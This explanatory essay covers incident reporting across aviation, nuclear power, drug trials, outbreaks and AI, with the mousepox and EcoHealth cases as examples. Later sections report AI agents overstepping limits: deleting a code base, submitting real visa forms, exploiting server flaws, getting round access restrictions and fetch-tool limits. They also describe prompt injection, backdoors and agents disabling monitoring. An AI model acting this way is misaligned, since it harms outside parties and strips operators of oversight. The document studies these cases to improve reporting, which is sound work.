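# Reporting unexpected failures in AI systems and biological experiments

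## What an incident report is and what it is for

An incident report is a notice, sent to a body that can act on it, that something has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong. It need not become public. Pilots send reports to aviation agencies, nuclear plant operators to their regulator, doctors and drug makers to health authorities, and laboratories that handle dangerous microbes to biosafety officials. Since 2023, a few governments have begun to require reports from companies that provide artificial intelligence (AI).

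Reporting exists because checks made in advance miss things. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, argues that even a perfectly designed safety policy cannot prevent every serious adverse outcome, so authorities need a way to learn of harms that appear only once people use a system. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests before release cover the failures that testers anticipate, under controlled conditions. A laboratory risk assessment has the same limit, because it lists only the routes of infection that its authors thought of.

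### Accident, incident, near miss and hazard

Different fields define "accident" and "incident" slightly differently. US aviation rules (published in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations) define an accident as an occurrence between boarding and disembarking in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. An incident is any other occurrence that affects or could affect safety. A WHO biosafety glossary likewise limits "accident" to inadvertent occurrences that cause actual harm, such as an infection.

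In AI, "incident" is the general term, and it includes the worst cases. The AI Incident Database is a public collection that began as a spreadsheet in 2018. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) explains why its organisers chose the word. "Accident", "failure" and "malfunction" exclude intentional harm, "vulnerability" and "hazard" do not name events, and "crash" and "catastrophe" are too specific.

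The fullest attempt to put the vocabulary in order for AI comes from Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, who reviewed the literature of safety science and drew from it a line of four stages:

- **Hazard:** a feature of a system, whether a capability or a standing condition, that makes it able to do harm.
- **Situation:** a hazard in an environment where it could cause harm.
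- **Near miss:** an event that could have caused harm but did not, generally because of circumstances beyond the system's control.
- **Harm event:** an event in which the system did cause harm.

Wei and Heim use "issues" for hazards and situations, which are states of affairs. They reserve "incident" for near misses and harm events, because in both cases something has happened.

One case they cite shows the difference. In 2025 an AI agent made by Replit, a company that sells programming tools, wiped a company's code base during a test run. An AI model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as text or code. An agent is a system that uses a model to pursue a goal by taking actions, in this case running commands on a computer. The hazard here is an agent that can delete files without asking anyone. Its developers might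 discover this through an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. They might run the evaluation in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where a mistake should not reach anything of value. When a customer connects the agent to working code and gives it permission to delete, the hazard becomes a situation. If the agent then sends the command to delete everything but the network connection happens to fail, that is a near miss. In the Replit case the deletion went through, which made it a harm event.

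A laboratory can pass through the same stages. Imagine a laboratory at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, that stores a virus people can catch by breathing it in. The virus is the hazard. WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* identifies biological agents as the hazards of laboratory work and notes that a hazard alone poses no risk to people. A situation arises when a technician starts work with the virus in a ventilated cabinet whose seal has failed. If the technician spills a sample and droplets escape into the room, but by luck nobody inhales them, the laboratory has had a near miss. If the technician inhales them and falls ill, the harm event is a laboratory-acquired infection.

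Many safety officers would call the failed seal a hazard, merging Wei and Heim's second stage with the first. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *OAS Safety Terms & Definitions*, for instance, defines an aviation hazard as any condition, act or set of circumstances that exposes the department to a risk of injury, damage or degraded operations. In that broader and more common sense, an over-broad permission to delete files is a hazard too. The choice between the two usages matters little. The distinction between issues and incidents matters more in practice, because people find them in different ways. People find a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone only if they look for it, through evaluations or inspections, whereas a customer, a bystander or a doctor who has never seen the system's internals may be the first to notice an incident.

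### Reports, investigations and disclosures

Writers on AI often use "reporting", "sharing" and "disclosure" interchangeably. Wei and Heim distinguish them by who tells whom. Reporting goes one way, through a formal procedure, from a party that knows of an incident to an institution responsible for oversight. Public disclosure goes from one party to everyone. Sharing goes in several directions among peers, formally or informally. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, also distinguishes sharing, reporting and incident response by timing. Sharing is continuous, a report follows a qualifying incident within a set window, and incident response, the work of containing the damage, starts as soon as someone identifies the problem.

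In an American university laboratory, a report may go first to the institutional biosafety committee, a local board that reviews research with recombinant nucleic acids (DNA or RNA joined from different sources) and synthetic ones (DNA or RNA made chemically). If the technician in the example tells the committee about the spill, that is a report. A warning to other laboratories that use the same cabinet is sharing, and a press release is public disclosure.

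The person who writes an incident report may know only that files vanished or that a colleague has a fever. Investigators usually establish the cause later. Aviation keeps even the investigation separate from blame. The Civil Aviation Authority of Sri Lanka's *Aircraft Accident and Incidents* states that identifying causes does not imply assigning fault or civil or criminal liability.

Disclosing a software vulnerability is another separate practice, although the same engineers may handle both. A vulnerability is a flaw that an outsider could exploit. A researcher who finds one, even if no incident has occurred, usually tells the maker privately and publishes only after the maker has had time to fix it. Wei and Heim avoid the word "vulnerability" for AI hazards because an agent can delete a company's code without any attacker being involved. Publishing details of a vulnerability can help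 an attacker, whereas other developers need the details of a safety hazard to avoid it, as Wei and Heim observe in the shorter 2026 version of their paper.

The US standards agency, NIST, plans to divide its guidance along this line. Its *AI Incident Management* (2026) sets out one strand on attacks against AI systems and another on AI misuse and malfunction. The two strands will overlap. McGregor notes that if a company's guardrails should have made its model refuse a request, a user who gets the answer anyway has both misused the model and breached its security.

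### Three purposes and the conflicts between them

People want incident reports for three reasons. The most urgent is emergency response, when someone has to cut off an AI agent's access, or treat a lab technician and trace their contacts. The second is learning, a slower process meant to get other people to change their products and procedures before the same thing happens to them. The third is accountability, which means finding who was responsible and imposing a correction or a penalty.

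A system that serves one of these purposes well may serve another badly. An emergency team needs a name and a telephone number within hours and can tolerate errors in the account. Learning requires a full account, including the parts that embarrass the person giving it. A technician who skipped a step before a spill will describe the mistake more readily to someone who cannot discipline anyone, and the report may not need to identify the technician to be useful for learning. Accountability does require names, because a regulator checking whether a laboratory trained its staff has to know which laboratory it was.

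Wei and Heim find that few reporting systems have both learning and accountability as goals. They exclude emergency systems, whose design differs sharply. They give the example of a voluntary scheme in which companies report directly to a regulator, which fails if the prospect of fines deters companies from reporting. McGregor describes the same difficulty for manufacturers, who need catalogues of their accidents and malfunctions to make better products, but whose records also bear on product liability. Speed also conflicts with thoroughness. The Frontier Model Forum warns against deadlines too short for proper analysis. This is a fair point about learning, though the Forum's members are among the companies that would have to meet the deadlines.

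Accountability can conflict with learning, but penalties can also prevent harm by deterring carelessness. The usual remedy is to run a separate reporting system for each purpose. In nuclear power, according to Wei and Heim, the reports that operators must send to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission serve accountability, while the International Atomic Energy Agency's system for governments to exchange experience serves learning. A body without power to punish can also collect the reports, as NASA does for aviation through its Aviation Safety Reporting System.

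The goal is one of seven choices that Wei and Heim say the designers of any reporting system have to make.

| Design choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning; accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies or governments may report; usually a government agency receives |
| Type of incident | Safety; rights; security |
| Stage of risk | Hazard; situation; near miss; harm event |
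| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open; confidential (only trusted parties know the name); anonymous |
| Action after the report | Sharing with trusted parties; public disclosure; audit or investigation; regulatory action |

Proposals for AI incident reporting have often left these choices open. Wei and Heim searched the literature in 2023 and early 2024 and coded 30 articles. Only three addressed all seven choices, 21 did not discuss the reporter's anonymity, and 18 did not say whether reporting would be mandatory.

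A norm and a legal duty differ in how they are enforced. A norm is an expectation that a profession, an employer or a group of companies holds. Someone who ignores it may lose standing or even a job, but faces no legal penalty. A legal duty rests on a statute or regulation, and failure to report can bring civil or criminal penalties. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes mandatory reporting, voluntary reporting by individuals and groups under clear guidelines, and citizen reporting by the public, journalists and watchdogs. It recommends combining all three, partly because voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

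### Two definitions of "AI incident"

A legal duty to report incidents needs a more precise definition of what to report than a norm does, because a company may be penalized for misjudging what it had to report. No definition of "AI incident" is generally accepted, and the two most widely used differ in how they treat near misses.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, requires harm. In the wording that Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out, an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

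- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

If the event "could plausibly lead to" such harm, the OECD calls it an AI hazard.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system is implicated. Incidents are "alleged" because the database's editors record publicly documented allegations and do not rule on whether each one is true. An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, a robot's dangerous movement qualifies if a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the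 robot detects the abnormal movement and shuts itself down.

Under these definitions, the agent's delete command that failed when the network connection dropped is an incident for the AI Incident Database and a hazard for the OECD. If the agent's own permission check had blocked the command, the database's editors would probably have left it out, but the OECD's wording could still cover it as a hazard. Because the database groups near misses with actual harm, and the OECD groups them with dangerous conditions that have not yet produced any event, a reader who wants to count near misses has to sort the records from either source again.

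Researchers who combine the collections have to do that sorting. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, pooled records from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and a third repository. For events found only in the OECD's monitor, the study kept those in which harm had occurred and dropped hazards and harmless events. It then used a language model to identify records of the same incident, with instructions to keep doubtful cases separate because a wrong merger would erase an incident. The collections also differ in their source material. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the OECD's monitor starts from clusters of news articles about a related event, and that some of its entries combine several events. A rise in either collection's total can therefore reflect press coverage or editorial practice as well as a change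 in how often AI does harm.

Opinion may be moving towards the broader definition. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are turning the OECD's reporting framework into a standard, with a target date of October 2027. The working draft, as presented in Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, covers any event that "results or can result in harm" and expressly mentions near misses. Sidhu and colleagues still list the definition as an open problem, along with whether a failure that recurs across many copies of one model is one incident or many. Legislatures have mostly avoided the general term and defined narrower categories, such as the "serious incident" in the European Union's AI Act.

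Neither the OECD nor the AI Incident Database requires an incident to be unexpected. Wei and Heim leave this requirement out of their definition on purpose, so that it covers deliberate misuse and harm from a system that worked as intended.

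## How rules define an unexpected failure

Some older reporting systems make surprise a condition of reporting. Surprise is hard to write into law because it depends on the observer. A failure that surprises a new engineer may be one that a colleague has predicted for months. Rules that use the idea therefore count an event as unexpected if it falls outside a baseline, which is a document written in advance that describes what should happen or what could go wrong. The baseline may be a list of side effects, a research protocol, an engineering analysis or a record of how many people usually fall ill in July. Without one, the people who would have to report an event can decide afterwards whether they expected it.

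### Drug trials and other research on people

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company, known as the sponsor, usually also prepares an investigator's brochure, which describes the drug's known risks for the doctors who run the trial. Under the eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, an adverse event counts as unexpected if the brochure leaves it out, or if the brochure describes it in less specific terms or as less severe than what actually happened. If a trial has no brochure, the sponsor compares the event with the risks described in the IND.

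The wording on specificity and severity greatly narrows which events count as expected. If the brochure mentions only hepatitis and raised liver enzymes, hepatic necrosis (the death of liver tissue) is unexpected because it is more severe. If the brochure mentions only strokes, an inflammation of the brain's blood vessels is unexpected because it is more specific. A side effect is also unexpected if the brochure mentions it only as an effect of similar drugs.

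The sponsor must report an individual case only if the event is serious as well as unexpected, and some evidence suggests that the drug caused it. Serious events include those that lead to death, a hospital stay or lasting disability. A single case can be enough evidence if the condition is uncommon and strongly associated with drugs, like Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a dangerous skin reaction. If the condition is common among the patients even without the drug, the sponsor needs an analysis showing that it occurs more often in those who take the drug.

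A second test covers a wider range of research on people that the US health department conducts or funds. The department's regulations require reports of "unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects or others" but do not define the phrase. The department's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) supplied a definition in guidance, which institutions may replace with another approach that satisfies the regulations. According to OHRP's *Reviewing and Reporting Unanticipated Problems Involving Risks to Subjects or Others* (2007), a problem must meet three criteria:

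- it is unexpected in "nature, severity, or frequency", given the study's documents and the people taking part;
- it is related, or possibly related, to taking part in the research;
- it suggests that the research puts people at greater risk of harm than anyone had recognised.

This baseline covers more than a brochure because it includes the expected course of a participant's own illness. In a chemotherapy trial whose documents warn of a severe loss of white blood cells, that loss is expected. Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, would be unexpected in a participant with no particular risk of it if the documents mentioned only a form of leukaemia. The harm may be physical, psychological, economic or social. Some problems qualify even though they hurt nobody, and these could include a dosing error that only raised a participant's risk.

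### Unanalysed conditions in nuclear plants

Before a nuclear plant operates, engineers calculate how it would behave under a range of faults and accidents. A third test uses those calculations as its baseline. The eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* requires an operator to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of any event that leaves the plant in "an unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades plant safety". The NRC published a newer set of rules in March 2026, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). These rules make the baseline explicit with the wording "a condition not analyzed under § 53.450", as it appears in the copy on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations.

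The NRC's *Event Report Guidelines* (2024) explains how to apply the test. For example, operators must report voids in the cooling system that could stop heat from leaving the reactor core, unless an earlier analysis found that such voids did not matter for safety. Operators do not have to report normal wear under this test, and they may use engineering judgement to decide whether a condition is unanalysed.

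A neighbouring clause, on serious damage to a plant's safety barriers, can be applied using a numerical baseline. In one example from the guidance, radiation readings at a reactor led to projections that 6 to 12 fuel rods had failed. Inspectors later found holes in about 300 rods, spread across 136 of the 157 fuel assemblies. Debris from earlier repairs had worn through the metal. The event was reportable because the failures exceeded the expected number.

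The requirement that safety be "significantly" degraded came from experience with an earlier rule. Until 2000, operators had to report any condition outside the plant's design basis, the conditions and limits its designers had planned for. This rule set a baseline but included no test of whether a departure from it mattered, and NRC staff concluded that it sometimes produced reports of events "with little safety significance". The Federal Register's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) records the rule's removal.

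The current wording may change. In the NRC's *Proposed Rule* (2024), staff wanted to abolish six other non-emergency notifications and keep this one. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the commission proposed a wider overhaul that would also update non-emergency reporting. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance lists 31 March 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

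### Unusual outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, determine when a government must notify the WHO of an outbreak or other health event. A few diseases, including smallpox, always require notification. For other events that might concern more than one country, officials use Annex 2 of the regulations, which contains four questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
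2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO.

In a hypothetical case, nine residents of an inland town come to hospital with severe pneumonia during two weeks in July, and two of them die. The hospital normally sees one or two such patients in a summer month, and tests for the usual causes find nothing. Officials answer yes to the first question because the numbers are large for the place and time. They answer yes to the second because the cause is unknown and so much pneumonia is unusual in summer. They answer no to the other two because none of the patients has travelled, no other country has reported similar cases, and they see no reason to expect restrictions. Since two of the four answers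 are yes, the government must notify.

Suppose instead that the tests found *Legionella*, a bacterium that people catch from contaminated water droplets and hardly ever from each other, and that the town's records showed a few cases from its cooling towers most summers. Nine cases and two deaths might still count as serious, but the cause, place and season would all be familiar. The answer to the second question would then be no, and the duty to notify would disappear even though the number of deaths was the same.

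Annex 2 can require notification of an expected event. A cholera outbreak that returns every rainy season is notifiable if it is serious and could spread across a border. In a drug trial, by contrast, a sponsor does not have to urgently report a single serious reaction that the brochure already describes in enough detail.

### Deadlines

The four tests have very different deadlines, and they start the clock at different moments.

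| Test | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | 15 calendar days | The sponsor determines that the event qualifies |
| Drug trials, fatal or life-threatening events | 7 calendar days | The sponsor first receives the information |
| Research on people | "Prompt"; OHRP recommends that reports reach the local review board in 1 week for serious adverse events and 2 weeks for other problems | The investigator learns of the event |
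| Nuclear plants | 8 hours | The condition occurs or comes to light; if recognising it takes an evaluation, the evaluation ends |
| International Health Regulations | 24 hours | National officials complete their assessment, for which they have 48 hours if the event is urgent |

Comparing an event with a baseline takes time, so several of these clocks start only after the comparison. The NRC argues that an earlier start would produce notifications that operators later had to retract. In one of its examples, an operator had confirmed four leaking fuel assemblies and suspected 12 more. It did not have to notify anyone while it ran further tests, which cleared the 12. But a slow evaluation also delays the report of a real failure. The drug rule avoids this delay for deaths by counting from the day the news arrives.

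The nuclear rule also covers events that nobody can yet explain. Once an operator has notified the NRC of an event, it must immediately report "information related to plant behavior that is not understood" (eCFR), even if it has not finished an analysis.

### Violations, rare failures and successes

A failure is unexpected if it departs from a prediction, whether or not anyone departed from instructions. A technician who works without gloves and catches an infection listed in the risk assessment has broken a rule, but the failure was expected. If another technician follows every step and falls ill by a route that the assessment did not list, the failure is unexpected even though nobody broke a rule.

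The law often separates rule-breaking from unexpected problems. OHRP lists serious or continuing noncompliance separately from unanticipated problems. The rule on written reports from nuclear plants, also in the eCFR, separates departures from a plant's technical specifications (the operating limits in its licence) from unanalysed conditions. For AI agents, the US agencies' definition of a control incident is based on uninstructed actions and broken limits.

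A failure can also be rare without being unexpected. If a brochure puts the rate of seizures at one participant in 1,000, about two seizures should be expected in a trial with 2,000 participants. Twelve would almost certainly mean that the true rate was higher. Five would be harder to interpret, because chance alone would produce five or more in about one such trial in twenty. The drug rule requires sponsors to report "any clinically important increase" in the rate of a serious suspected reaction, but it sets no statistical threshold. OHRP notes that in many studies, an unexpectedly high frequency becomes visible only when someone analyses the data on all participants.

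Results can also be unexpectedly good. A drug may lower blood pressure twice as much as the protocol predicted, or an AI model may solve a problem that its developers thought it couldn't. These results depart from the baseline as much as a failure would. Whether they call for a report depends on what they suggest about risk, which OHRP's third criterion addresses. For example, the drug's stronger effect would be a problem if it made participants faint.

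### Three objections

The drug rule removes most of the benefit of writing a vague baseline, a tactic that critics of such tests may worry about. An event has to match the brochure's list in specificity and severity to count as expected, so a vague entry such as "liver problems" covers very little. A sponsor who wants fewer unexpected events to report has to write a more precise brochure. On the same principle, an AI developer whose documentation warned that an agent "may take unintended actions" could not call the deletion of a customer's files expected.

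This reply works best where experts share a vocabulary. Doctors agree that hepatic necrosis is worse than raised liver enzymes. AI developers have no equally settled way to decide whether "deletes files without asking" is a more specific form of "exceeds its permissions" or a separate failure.

The second objection is that a thorough author can also avoid having to report failures, by listing every one imaginable in great detail. In medicine, a brochure full of grave harms makes a trial harder to run, because a local review board must judge the listed risks reasonable before it approves the study, and participants read about foreseeable risks before they consent. The nuclear test requires more than a list: an operator must report voids unless an analysis has shown them to be harmless. A proposal to tie AI incident reports to safety cases would likewise compare the event with an argument backed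 by evidence.

These safeguards reduce the problem but don't remove it. A developer that needs no outside approval has little reason to keep its list of expected failures short, and failures on that list can still be disastrous. The objection therefore holds against any system that requires reports only for surprising failures. The nuclear rules avoid this weakness because an operator must report a seriously degraded safety barrier even if an analysis had predicted the damage. Annex 2 avoids it because answering yes to two of its other questions can be enough to require a report.

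Once people know how an event turned out, they tend to believe that they could have predicted it. A developer can use this hindsight to argue that a failure was foreseeable and so not reportable, and an investigator can use it to blame staff for missing a warning that was obvious only afterwards. The remedy is to judge the event against a dated document. Under the drug rule, the sponsor must use the version of the brochure that was in force when the event happened. An expert's later opinion that liver damage was always likely makes no difference.

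The more a test relies on judgement, the more easily hindsight can bias it. OHRP's baseline includes each participant's "predisposing risk factor profile", and a doctor who already knows the diagnosis may find risk factors that nobody had noticed. Hindsight can similarly influence nuclear operators who rely on engineering judgement. The best protection is probably to have someone who did not work on the project compare what happened with what was expected.

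### Unknown unknowns in AI

For general-purpose AI, the larger difficulty is writing the baseline. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Known unknowns are questions that developers can already ask, such as how a model will behave in a high-stakes setting. Unknown unknowns include new capabilities and uses that nobody had thought of. A developer can therefore include only the known unknowns in a baseline, as open questions.

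Gailmard and colleagues see this as a reason to have incident reporting. They point to the FDA's reporting systems for drugs and medical devices, which allow the agency to monitor for risks it has not specified in advance. But they recommend starting with a clear and narrow set of mandatory criteria for severe events, such as safety-critical failures, emergent malicious behaviour and security breaches. They argue that broad criteria would overwhelm an agency with poor reports. Voluntary reports would cover less severe harms, and regular reviews would extend the mandatory list as new risks appeared. California has amended its data breach law in this way, adding types of information such as biometric identifiers.

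These two positions are in tension because a narrow list of named events is likely to miss failures that nobody could have named in advance. Voluntary reporting only partly fills this gap because, as Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge, it suffers from under-reporting. The drug rule suggests a way to reconcile the two positions. It covers only serious harms that the drug may have caused, but it requires a report of any such harm that is absent from the list. An AI rule could similarly require a report of any severe event outside the developer's written account of what its system does and how it can fail. Such a rule would produce few reports and still cover failures that nobody anticipated, provided that the result was severe.

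It would work less well for failures that become alarming only when they recur. Gailmard and colleagues warn that it is hard to judge the size of a risk from reports without base rates, such as how often people use a model and for what. Ten reports of deleted files could come from 1,000 sessions or from 10 million, and only the developer may know which. They add that reporters must be able to recognise a reportable event. A customer who has never seen the developer's baseline can report that files are gone, but cannot judge whether the developer expected the deletion.

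## Surprising results in biology and unasked-for actions by AI

Most of the rules described so far would not have covered one of the best-known surprises in biology, because only the prediction was wrong. Biology should otherwise suit a rule about unexpected failures, since a scientist who runs an experiment knows what it was supposed to do, unlike a customer whose files have vanished.

### The mousepox experiment

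In the late 1990s Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and colleagues in Canberra were trying to develop a contraceptive for mice, whose population explosions devastate Australian grain crops. They planned to spread it with a modified mousepox virus that would make a female's immune system attack her own eggs. To strengthen the effect, they added a mouse gene that helps regulate the immune response. The altered virus turned out to be far deadlier than the original, killing mice of a strain that normally survives mousepox and some vaccinated mice. The team published the result in the *Journal of Virology* in February 2001.

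Mousepox does not make people ill, but the virus belongs to the same genus as smallpox, and vaccination is the main protection against it. Many readers immediately compared mousepox to smallpox.

The result departed from the baseline in two ways, since biologists already knew that the strain was resistant and that the vaccine worked. But no virus left the laboratory, nobody fell ill and the researchers broke no rule, so in Wei and Heim's terms the team had discovered a hazard, and no incident had occurred.

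The content of a report would have depended on who received it. A biosafety officer would have wanted to hear about the altered virus, because the staff's risk assessment described a milder one and an escape could have wiped out colonies of laboratory mice. Scientists working on other viruses needed a warning that a gene added for a harmless purpose could make a virus more dangerous. A security official would have worried about spreading the knowledge that a virus can be made to overcome vaccination, an information hazard that grows with every additional reader. The published paper warned the scientists and told everyone else at the same time. Jackson told *New Scientist*, which broke the story in January 2001, that the team wanted to warn the public that the technology existed.

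OHRP's third criterion, that there is a greater risk than anyone had recognised, would have fit the case well if it had covered research on viruses as well as people.

Two other Canberra immunologists, Müllbacher and Lobigs, denied that the result was a surprise. In a reply in the same journal later in 2001, *Creation of Killer Poxvirus Could Have Been Predicted*, they argued that earlier published work already pointed to it. They may well have been right about the science, but that would not have settled whether to report the result, because the project's plan predicted infertile mice and the mice died. If anything, their argument is a reason for a report to also address why nobody who reviewed the plan had noticed the warning in the literature.

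In *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), which discusses the mousepox work, a committee of the US National Research Council instead listed seven kinds of experiment that deserve expert review before they start or, if already done, before they are published in full. One is any experiment that would show how to make a vaccine ineffective. Such a list applies whether or not the result surprised anyone, so it avoids the argument over what Jackson's team should have foreseen. But it covers only the outcomes its writers thought of, and the committee wrote this one with mousepox in mind.

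### Ten times the growth of the parent virus

A more precise rule appeared in a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In 2014 NIH began funding EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, to study bat coronaviruses and the risk that they would spread to people. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Later that year the US government paused funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make certain respiratory viruses more dangerous.

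In 2016 NIH staff asked whether the pause covered EcoHealth's plans to work with viruses that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth replied that it did not expect these viruses to be more dangerous. NIH accepted the prediction but required EcoHealth to stop experiments with any altered virus that grew more than one log better than its parent, and to send the data to NIH and to the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee.

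A log is a factor of ten. If *A* is the amount of altered virus and *P* the amount of parent virus, the altered virus is log₁₀(*A*/*P*) logs higher, so the condition applied when *A* was more than ten times *P*. A virus at five times its parent's level is 0.7 logs higher, and one at a hundred times its parent's level is two logs higher.

This is about as exact as a baseline can be, but it doesn't specify when or how to measure the two amounts. The invented figures below show how much those choices matter.

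| Day after infection | Parent virus | Altered virus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 2 logs |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 1 log |
| 7 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | none |

Researchers who go by the day 2 results have to stop work and notify NIH. If they instead compare the highest level each virus reached, they may continue, because the difference is exactly one log and the rule applies only to differences of more than one log. The day 7 results give them no reason to stop or notify NIH.

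The real dispute was similar. In one experiment, mice infected with altered viruses had well over ten times as much viral genetic material in their lungs in the first days as mice infected with the parent virus, but the gap had closed by the end. In October 2021 Lawrence Tabak, NIH's principal deputy director, wrote to Congress that mice given an altered virus had also become sicker. He called this result unexpected and wrote that EcoHealth had not reported it right away, even though the grant required it to. He added that the viruses in the study were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source.

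EcoHealth disagreed. It pointed out that it had included data from the work in a routine progress report in April 2018, and that nobody at NIH had objected. It also argued that the experiment had measured copies of genetic material rather than live virus, so the figures did not show that growth had exceeded the limit.

In January 2023, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS), NIH's parent agency, published an audit. The auditors found that NIH had given EcoHealth only limited guidance on complying with the condition, but they did not rule on whose reading of the data was correct. NIH had eventually concluded that the growth exceeded the limit, based on a progress report that was nearly two years late and that its staff had taken almost as long to request. The auditors said NIH had missed opportunities to oversee the research and might otherwise have acted sooner to reduce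 its risks. EcoHealth had also been unable to obtain scientific records from the Wuhan institute. In January 2025, HHS barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years, citing breaches of the grant's terms.

The condition was a good idea, but NIH specified it badly. NIH had let the work proceed based on a prediction, and the condition named in advance an observation that would count against that prediction, which few reporting rules do. But NIH should also have specified what to measure, on which day, and how to handle doubtful results, preferably by having them sent to NIH. EcoHealth had to decide whether to stop its own project, and the ambiguity gave it room to decide against stopping.

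Growth was also a narrow measure. Tabak's letter stressed that the mice became sicker, and a virus could make mice sicker without growing ten times better. Growth doesn't show whether a vaccine still works either, and the vaccine's failure was the most alarming part of the mousepox result.

### Limits instead of predictions

Three US agencies define control incidents involving AI agents without relying on predictions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits set by the operator.

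A control incident has to be caused by an agent. The agencies contrast this with a cybersecurity incident, in which the target is a computer system or its information. If an agent breaks into another company's server without instructions, the event is both. An agent that makes a payment or moves a machine without authorisation has caused a control incident even if it hasn't broken into anything.

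The actions must be significant, but the agencies do not define "significant". They ask each organisation to write its own criteria and severity scores, and they list a common scoring system as future work.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to act. An attacker can direct an agent through prompt injection, hiding commands in a web page or document that the agent will read, or by planting a backdoor that makes the model misbehave when it receives a secret signal. The agencies count the resulting actions as instructed, so they do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident.

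They do not explain this exclusion, but there are good reasons for it. An agent that obeys a planted command has done what somebody wanted. The weakness is that an attacker could give it orders, and security teams already have methods and reporting channels for such intrusions. An agent that breaks its limits without an attacker points to a problem in its training or in how its operator set it up. If a collection of reports mixed the two, nobody could use it to work out how often agents exceed their limits unprompted.

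The exclusion makes events harder to classify, because someone must first establish that no attacker was involved, and a command hidden in one of the hundreds of pages an agent has read may be hard to find. Some events will also combine actions the attacker instructed with actions the agent took unprompted. Suppose an attacker tricks an agent into copying a file, and the agent then deletes the activity log, which the attacker never mentioned. The deletion could still be a control incident.

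The actions must also compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". A control may be technical, such as a block on certain websites, or a sentence in the agent's instructions. "Implicit" extends the definition to unwritten limits. The operator must have imposed the policy, control or measure either to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. An agent that switches off the software monitoring it compromises a control meant for oversight, even if it completes its task perfectly.

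A control incident need not cause harm or affect anyone outside the organisation. It may happen during development, testing or ordinary use. An event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident, but did not become one, is a near miss.

An unasked-for action by an AI system counts even if people expected it. The agencies advise operators to build their defences "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations". In the mousepox experiment, everyone stayed within the approved limits, but the prediction failed. A system meant to catch both kinds of event needs one baseline for what people expected and another for what they allowed.

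### Testing the definition on Anthropic's cases

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, supplied a set of test cases in the same month. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token (a digital pass);
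- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool with which Claude fetches web pages.

The company did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Journalists have since identified some of the organisations.

The visa applications are the clearest case. Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's less advanced models was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it, the model went to the live State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one to May 2026 and 19 to August, and reports that the department had not processed any of them when reviewers discovered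 what had happened.

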